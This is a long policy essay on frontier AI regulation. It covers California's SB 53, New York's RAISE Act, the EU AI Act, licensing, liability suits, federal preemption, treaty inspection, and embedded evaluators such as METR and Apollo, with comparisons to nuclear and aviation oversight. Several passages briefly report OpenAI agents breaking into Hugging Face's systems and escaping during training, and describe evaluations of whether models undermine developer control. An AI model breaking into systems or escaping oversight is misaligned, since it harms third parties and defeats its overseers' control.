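California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

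SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places the heaviest duties on those that also had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they look for catastrophic risks, what safeguards they apply and how they protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). By the time they release a new model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessments. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also bars retaliation against employees who report serious dangers.

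Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the act's fines at no more than $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can seek them. A large developer must also follow its own framework, which turns a voluntary safety policy into a legal duty. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

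The definitions are narrow. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal personally directs a model through an attack on hospital networks, the attack therefore falls outside the definition, whatever the damage. A developer whose model weights are stolen must report a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in 2026 hurt nobody physically, so the break-in would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed much greater catastrophic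 risk.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stronger bill. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that they amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, dropped the ban and brought most of the text into line with California's law. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The final act also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes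 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is still tougher than California's law in two respects, as Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation. Large developers will pay for the office.

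One clause of the amendments, in New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), resembles licensing because it bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, and the office cannot reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company it could apply to.

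### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the model's training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to do harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses this risk, and the European Commission can designate others. Providers of these models must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks they find, secure the model and report serious incidents.

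These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, but it did not propose changing these dates.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act (systemic risk) |
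|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties 2 August 2025, enforcement 2 August 2026 |
| Strictest duties apply above | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | 10²⁵ operations, or by designation |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
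| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a model | None in the act | None in the act | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

The power to order a model's withdrawal, in the last row, matters more than the fines. In the invented example from the first section, with a 1% chance of catastrophe, full release earns the company 20, which is 4.4 more than staged release. A fine of 3% of turnover reaches 4.4 only if the company's whole turnover is about 147, about seven times what this model brings in. An order to withdraw the model puts all 20 at risk. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. The Commission steps in afterwards, and a recall doesn't remove weights that people have already downloaded.

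### Licensing

Under licensing, a developer may not train or release a model until a regulator approves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out how governments could build such a system in stages. Developers would first have to notify the regulator of any very large training run they planned. Later they would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do. Eventually they would need the regulator's approval before starting the run. After training, independent testers would examine the model, and the regulator could allow its release or demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

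The penalties in Belfield's scheme include a halt to unauthorised training and sanctions on the developers and data centres responsible. Governments could also refuse a developer the advanced chips it needs to train a frontier model. Such a ban would be hard to evade, because few companies make the chips and a frontier data centre is too big to hide easily.

No US law works this way, and under the June order's own terms, its testing provisions cannot be read as authority for a licence. The nearest American proposal is a Senate bill that the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported, citing Reuters, that under the bill the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal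 court. The negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government would have.

A power to block models is weaker than a power to license them because the agency has to show that a model is too dangerous to release, whereas under licensing the developer has to show that it is safe enough. If tests are inconclusive, as they often will be for a new kind of model, the model stays off the market under licensing, but an agency with only a power to block may lack grounds to stop its release.

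The invented example shows roughly what licensing could gain and lose. The table compares the net value for society when the company decides alone and when a licensing agency decides. The agency takes the blame for all the harm but gets credit for only 10% of the benefit.

| Chance of catastrophe | Company decides | Agency decides | Best choice for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Full release, 80 | Staged release, 58 | Full release, 80 |
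| 0.5% | Full release, 0 | Withhold, 0 | Staged release, 50 |
| 1% | Full release, −100 | Withhold, 0 | Staged release, 40 |
| 2% | Full release, −300 | Withhold, 0 | Staged release, 20 |

The agency is too cautious in every row. Society is 22 worse off under the agency than under the company when the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, and 300 better off when the chance is 2%. Licensing therefore appeals to people who think the danger is large or very uncertain, but not to those who think it is small. A legislature can make the agency less cautious by telling it to count the benefits. For example, a House discussion draft from June, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), defines acceptable risk mitigation partly in terms of a frontier model's anticipated benefits.

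### Liability and the 2026 lawsuits

Liability makes a developer pay after its model has done harm. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Legislators can make this easier to prove by writing the duty into a statute. The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft, for example, would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Legislators can also choose strict liability, under which the developer pays however careful it was.

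Under liability, no official has to estimate the danger. The company, which knows its model best, has to weigh the danger because it will pay if it gets this wrong. But a company can't pay more than it has. In the example, it pays for 2% of a catastrophe that does 20,000 in harm, which is 400. It would prefer staged release only if it expected to pay at least about 890. A legislature could require it to carry that much insurance, as Congress has long required of nuclear plants, but insurers would need some way to price a disaster that has never happened. Liability is even harder to establish in cases of misuse, because a developer can blame the criminal. The RAISE Act expressly preserves that defence and gives victims no right to sue over breaches of the act itself.

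Courts can also act before harm occurs by issuing an injunction, which orders someone to do or stop doing something. Several plaintiffs asked for one in 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity.

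An injunction could stop an AI developer, and a judge can impose one without waiting for Congress. A lawsuit can also force companies to hand over internal documents that no disclosure law covers. But a court can act only when someone brings a case, and the plaintiff needs a legal injury. A private plaintiff under California's unfair-competition law must have lost money or property, a requirement that is hard to meet for people who fear a future catastrophe. To win an early injunction, plaintiffs generally have to persuade the judge that they will probably win the case and will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The order binds only the companies in the case, so their competitors can carry on. A judge also cannot test whether a new model is safe and has to choose between the two sides' experts.

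Another lawsuit would penalise AI companies for slowing down. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he would match Anthropic's commitment. Four paying chatbot subscribers then filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of breaking antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. The subscribers may well lose, since companies can respond to each other's public statements without making an agreement. But if there was an agreement, safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for an agreement among engineers not to compete on price. This is one of the better arguments for legislation, because companies don't need an agreement with each other if the law requires them to slow down.

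### Should federal law override the states?

The American frontier AI laws in force so far are state laws, and the Trump administration wants to stop them. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later. Senator Brian Schatz and other senators responded with a bill to cancel the order (Office of Sen. Brian Schatz, *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium*). Only Congress can settle the matter in general, by passing a federal law that overrides (or "preempts") the states' laws.

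New York copied most of California's definitions and duties for frontier models, and a company that reports an incident within 72 hours will normally meet both states' deadlines. New York's office may also accept reports made under an equally strict federal rule. For frontier models, this weakens the argument for letting Congress override state laws, which is that a model is the same product everywhere and fifty sets of rules would waste effort without making it safer. States object mainly that Congress could remove their laws and put something weaker, or nothing, in their place.

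Federal override of state AI laws has therefore become a bargaining chip. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". In July, they and other members introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act would set national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary with the developer's size.

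### The bill that one senator blocked

Warner had already introduced a stricter bill in July. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* that it would have made government testing of the most advanced models compulsory but left incident reports voluntary. Developers would have had to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before releasing it. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists fines of at least $100,000 a day for as long as a model stayed available in breach of the rules. At the minimum rate, 30 days of fines would equal New York's highest penalty.

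On 29 September, hours before the White House released the accord, Warner tried to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

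Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, objected. He said that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, that he preferred a role for "independent judges", and that a federal law also had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He also warned against legislating hastily and said he was still working on his own bill with Thune and Klobuchar.

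The failure is little evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill, because there was no vote. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed other proposals that had no date for a vote: Kennedy's bill, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and a safety bill from Hawley. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders to hold a vote. But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether a bipartisan bill would appear before the election. Both parties had members who wanted binding rules, but they disagreed about who should run the tests and what should happen to state law.

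Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January 2027, so Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee chair and Thune will no longer decide what reaches the Senate floor. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged strong legislation much more likely, although AI seems to have decided few races. Any bill still needs either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. A deal that gives Democrats compulsory testing and Republicans an override of state laws is easier to imagine than a law that one party writes alone.

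### What OpenAI would accept

OpenAI already supports roughly that kind of deal. In September, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the most supportive of the bipartisan Senate talks. Besides disclosure and compulsory testing, OpenAI's June blueprint calls for large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and protect unreleased weights from theft, with enforceable consequences for breaking the rules. OpenAI also opposes any blanket exemption from liability for severe harms.

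The blueprint has some important omissions. It would give the US testing centre, then called CAISI, no power to block a release. Compulsory testing would begin only "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", but the blueprint sets no date for this and names no one to decide when CAISI is ready. It also doesn't specify how large the penalties would be. The duty to report incidents applies to deployed models, so it might not cover agents that escape during training or testing, as OpenAI's own did that summer. The blueprint does propose periodic outside assessments of powerful models in internal use, which might catch some of the same problems later.

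OpenAI has a fair reason to be cautious about the testing centre, since mandatory testing by an understaffed agency would delay every developer and catch little. But Congress could prevent this by setting a start date and paying for enough staff. OpenAI also writes that democratic processes should determine the pace of AI innovation, and it is hard to see how they could if the developer always makes the final decision on release.

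### Inspection by treaty

National laws can't reach a developer that trains and uses its models entirely in another country. The usual proposal for closing this gap is an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them. They also declare their nuclear material and let IAEA inspectors check it. The inspectors can't punish a breach, but the agency's board can refer the country to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

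Belfield adapts this to AI with an International AI Agency, which would both promote access to the technology and check safeguards. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the agency would check that it did so properly. The agency would grow out of existing cooperation between national testing institutes, then move on to trial inspections of data centres. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips. Export controls would impose this penalty, and it wouldn't need a Security Council vote.

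Inspectors would need to detect a secret training run without reading a company's code. Belfield describes one method, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

Chips are in some ways easier to track than nuclear material. According to Belfield, each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. But anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them, which is impossible with plutonium. The scheme also assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous computing power. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would make it much less useful. The nuclear record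 is also mixed. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He can't require any country to take part, and his term ends on 31 December. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate after the superpowers produced their first drafts, even though both wanted it. The United States and China have not even signed the Paris Call, which is much weaker.

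### Objections

The record best supports the objection that binding rules take too long. More than five years passed between the EU's first proposal in April 2021 and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models. New York will have taken 18 months to go from passing a bill to putting a weaker version into force. Supporters answer that an agency can update the details faster, as New York's new office may. They also point out that part of the delay is a choice. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI bills before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

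Fixed thresholds also become outdated. A limit of 10²⁶ operations was high when legislators chose it, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly on the related ground that smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. Belfield answers that a regulator can know how much computing a run will use before it starts, but often learns what a model can do only after training or even release. Computing is therefore a reasonable trigger for a first look, though a poor measure of danger. The revenue threshold also leaves a gap, because a laboratory with billions from investors but few customers escapes most of the duties. It must still report incidents in New York, but the attorney general can fine only large developers.

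Giving a regulator more power also gives companies more reason to capture it. Relying on judges, as Cruz prefers, would partly address this, because judges don't depend on the industry for information or future jobs as a specialist agency's staff can. New York makes developers pay for the office that oversees them, but the risk of capture is limited because the state sets the charge and developers can't switch to a friendlier regulator. Publishing the reports helps outsiders spot a captured agency, although developers can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security.

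Moving to another country would do little to free developers from strict rules, though critics also warn that such rules will drive them away. The RAISE Act applies to models operating in New York and the EU's AI Act to models on the European market, wherever the developer trained them. A company can escape these laws only by giving up those customers, and some do, at least for a time. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. A large market therefore has much more power than a small country to impose rules on foreign developers, but it may get some products later or not at all.

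The burden on small firms depends mostly on how the rules are designed. The strictest American duties now fall on a handful of companies, and Belfield expects compliance to cost them a small fraction of what they spend on a frontier model. California's legislators exempted smaller developers, but wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. If that happens, legislators will have to choose between burdening small firms and leaving dangerous models uncovered by the law.

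## The case for independent inspectors under public supervision

An agency that regulates frontier models needs staff who understand them, but developers can pay such people far more than a government can. Supporters of independent inspection would therefore split the work. Elected officials would decide how much risk the public should accept, private specialists called independent verifiers would check whether each developer stays within that limit, and a government agency would check the verifiers. Verifiers who do the job badly would lose their licence.

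The best-known version comes from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic. They developed the idea further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

### A market for inspection

Their scheme has four steps, which would look like this for frontier models. The risk limit is invented.

1. The government sets an outcome and leaves the method open. It might decide that no model may carry more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe.
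2. Companies and nonprofits apply to become verifiers. The government licenses several of them, and each has to show that its own approach achieves the outcome.
3. The law requires every developer to hire a licensed verifier. The developer chooses which one, pays it and has to meet its requirements.
4. The government audits the verifiers. It can attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it.

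Verifiers compete on price and convenience but aren't supposed to compete on leniency, because every licence requires the same outcome. A verifier can drop an outdated test without waiting for a legislature, which partly answers the complaint that safety rules go out of date too quickly. A verifier licensed in several countries could also examine a model once for all of them.

Most proposals in US states make certification optional and reward developers who get it. Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in the California Senate in 2025. In an early version, the attorney general would license private bodies to certify developers, each with its own plan for keeping AI risks acceptable, and could revoke the licence of any body that ignored its plan or lost its independence from the industry. A certified developer would gain a defence in court if someone sued over injury or damage. The bill didn't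 pass that year, but Fathom, a nonprofit that backed it, has promoted the idea in other states. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar bargain, but the legal protection would cover only harm that customers cause by misusing a model.

Rewarding certified companies with protection from liability also gives them less reason of their own to be careful. In the invented example from the first section, the company pays for 2% of the harm, so it switches from full to staged release once the chance of catastrophe passes 2.2%. If a certificate protected it from all liability, full release would be worth 20 to the company and staged release 12, however dangerous the model was. Preventing a dangerous full release would then depend entirely on the verifier refusing the certificate. Both proposals offer less protection than that, but even partial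 protection makes the company less careful.

### Why a licence may not be enough

The government can revoke a bad verifier's licence only if it can tell that the verifier is bad. In road safety, one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, officials can count crashes, but catastrophes from frontier models are too rare to judge verifiers by. Suppose one verifier passes models that each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe, and another passes only models with a 0.1% chance. After each has passed 20 models, the first still has an 82% chance of a clean record and the second a 98% chance, so the government would usually see no difference between their records.

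A public agency would have to judge the verifiers by their methods, which are immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and developers don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. The agency could plant known flaws in test models and count how many each verifier finds. This would expose lazy verifiers, but it would test them only on kinds of flaw that someone had already thought of.

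Verifiers also need to keep their clients. Suppose a verifier has *n* equally valuable clients, and one wants a certificate it doesn't deserve. If the verifier refuses, it loses 1/*n* of its business. If it agrees, it risks losing its licence and all its business. Refusing makes financial sense only if the chance of losing the licence is greater than 1/*n*. That threshold is 10% with ten clients and 50% with two. With a single client the threat never works, because refusing also loses the verifier all its business. Six companies signed the White House accord. If three verifiers shared them equally, each would have two clients, so the government would have to catch more than half of all undeserved certificates.

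*Both eyes open* (2023), a game-theory paper on regulatory markets, asks how many verifiers such a market would contain and whether AI companies would buy them out. It also warns against paying verifiers only for the unsafe behaviour they catch, because developers would learn how hard the verifiers look and adjust accordingly, and verifiers would have little reason to invent better tests. The paper recommends that governments reward every verifier except those that missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected.

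The arithmetic treats a verifier as a single decision-maker, which is too generous. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so even a small chance of ruin should have kept the firm honest. But the Houston partners who handled the account depended on Enron far more than the firm did. After both companies collapsed, Congress let companies keep paying for their own audits but tightened the rules in 2002. A committee of independent directors must now hire the auditor, auditors can't sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and a public board inspects audit firms and can bar them from doing these audits.

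No such board oversees the external auditors in the White House accord. No agency licenses them, sets the standard they apply or checks their work. Each company can pick a lenient auditor or replace a strict one. An honest auditor could still be useful, because its report goes to independent directors who might otherwise hear only from management. But if the directors ignore the report, the auditor has no public authority to turn to.

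### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers mostly saw a finished model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues that this is too late because a model can do harm inside the company long before the public gets it. The danger also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Apollo's example is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose during development, so testing the final version couldn't have caught it.

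Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. In a September 2026 essay calling on the industry to slow down, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having them permanently. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, examine how it trains models, and report incidents. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic acted first, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access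 to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team's six members have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will study whether training rewards models for undermining their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice if a model tried. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

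Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised. The assessors' access is tailored to particular projects and is narrower than an employee's. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Goodfire's role is also hard to call inspection, because it will help OpenAI's researchers find problems in training runs, and those researchers are the main audience for its findings. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, which makes the worry about buyouts in *Both eyes open* plausible.

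### What they can see, publish and stop

METR finished the first large assessment of this kind on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about 2.5 full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. An outsider who could test only published models could not have estimated AI's share with any confidence.

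Readers can't check most of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which is a sensible worry if the danger comes partly from a race. METR was able to share its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic can't veto a finding, but it decides what counts as sensitive under the agreed categories.

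Anthropic also narrowed the investigation midway through by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion on this, so nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But without such a check, outsiders have to take a company's word that it is keeping a promise to put more effort into safety.

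OpenAI's terms restrict Apollo differently. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. The right to disclose gaps matters because readers who know what is missing can judge how much to trust the rest.

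The evaluators have used their freedom to disagree. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion, although METR reached the same conclusion from other evidence. Anthropic had, for example, counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR expected the company to revise the report. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review sixteen weeks after that date, by which time Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

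Neither company has given its evaluators a power to stop anything.

### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

Two American industries have tried to combine private checking with public authority, and the results were very different. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the owners of US nuclear plants feared that one careless operator could destroy the whole industry. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company running a US nuclear plant joined.

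About every two years, an INPO team of about twenty people, including staff from other companies' plants, spends around two weeks at each site. They watch the operators at work, interview managers and grade the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. The grades aren't public, but the heads of the other nuclear companies see them at an annual meeting. A jointly owned insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and charges well-graded plants less. Since 1975, federal law has also required every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. Each company therefore has a financial stake in the safety of the others' plants, a dependence reflected in the title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

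INPO can't shut down a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can, and it keeps its own inspectors at every site. The two bodies needed each other at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room operators slept on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and within months the company's two most senior executives had left. The threat of a long closure evidently made the directors take INPO's criticism more seriously.

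Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how well a plant runs, fell from about seven per plant a year in 1980 to about one in 1990. INPO can't take all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO and the NRC could also both miss the same problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO hadn't caught the damage on its visits, and the NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection that would have found it.

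### Delegated checking of the 737 MAX

For decades, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied on manufacturers' engineers to approve parts of designs on its behalf, because it doesn't have enough staff to examine every part of every aircraft. From 2009, Boeing ran this work through an in-house unit whose members it chose, paid and managed. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated most of the certification work on the 737 MAX to that unit.

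The MAX had new software called MCAS that pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A single faulty sensor could trigger it. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful as first planned, but didn't tell the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn. Those officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf reported feeling undue pressure.

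Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Rosenbacke and colleagues rightly treat the case as a lesson about letting a manufacturer check its own product, but the FAA's own conduct after the first crash was at least as damaging. Its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded them only after the second crash, later than most other countries. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say over who joins the manufacturers' units that do certification work on its behalf, and banned manufacturers from interfering with that work.

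### Four conditions

The industry paid the inspectors in both cases, so the source of the money doesn't explain the difference. INPO's budget comes from dues, so no single plant can cut it off, and a plant that left would lose its insurance. A Boeing engineer who refused to approve a design was defying the company that decided on promotions. Rosenbacke and colleagues state the test as "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". The first question distinguishes INPO from Boeing's unit better than the second.

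The important difference was that in nuclear power, bad news reached people who could act on it, such as the insurer, other chief executives and the regulator, while at Boeing, important facts stayed within the company until it was too late. This didn't depend on publicity, since peer inspection kept working after a federal appeals court let the NRC keep INPO reports secret in 1992. Both industries had a regulator with the power to halt operations, but the NRC used that power at Peach Bottom before anyone was hurt.

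The table applies these conditions to the precedents and to current AI arrangements. The last row describes Hadfield and Clark's proposal, which no government has adopted for frontier AI.

| Inspector | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | Who sees the results | Who can halt operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | All plant owners together | No single owner | Other owners, the insurer and the regulator, but not the public | The NRC |
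| Boeing's unit | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing, and the FAA in part | The FAA |
| METR at Anthropic | Donors | Anthropic, by ending access | The public, after redactions | Anthropic |
| Auditor under the accord | The company, unless the auditor declines payment | The company | A committee of the company's board | The company |
| Licensed verifier | The developer | The developer, by switching; the government, by revoking the licence | The verifier and the government | The verifier, by refusing certification, if the law requires it |

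METR does best on the first condition. Unlike Arthur Andersen, it takes no payment for its assessments, and it says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But companies give it free use of their models, and it can't do this work without their permission. METR noted in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

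*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, has too few people, and holds no authority that Anthropic can't take back. Gyges also argues that presenting METR as a real check could weaken the push for proper oversight. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied having claimed to audit anyone or to provide meaningful oversight. The criticism therefore applies mostly to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who have state backing.

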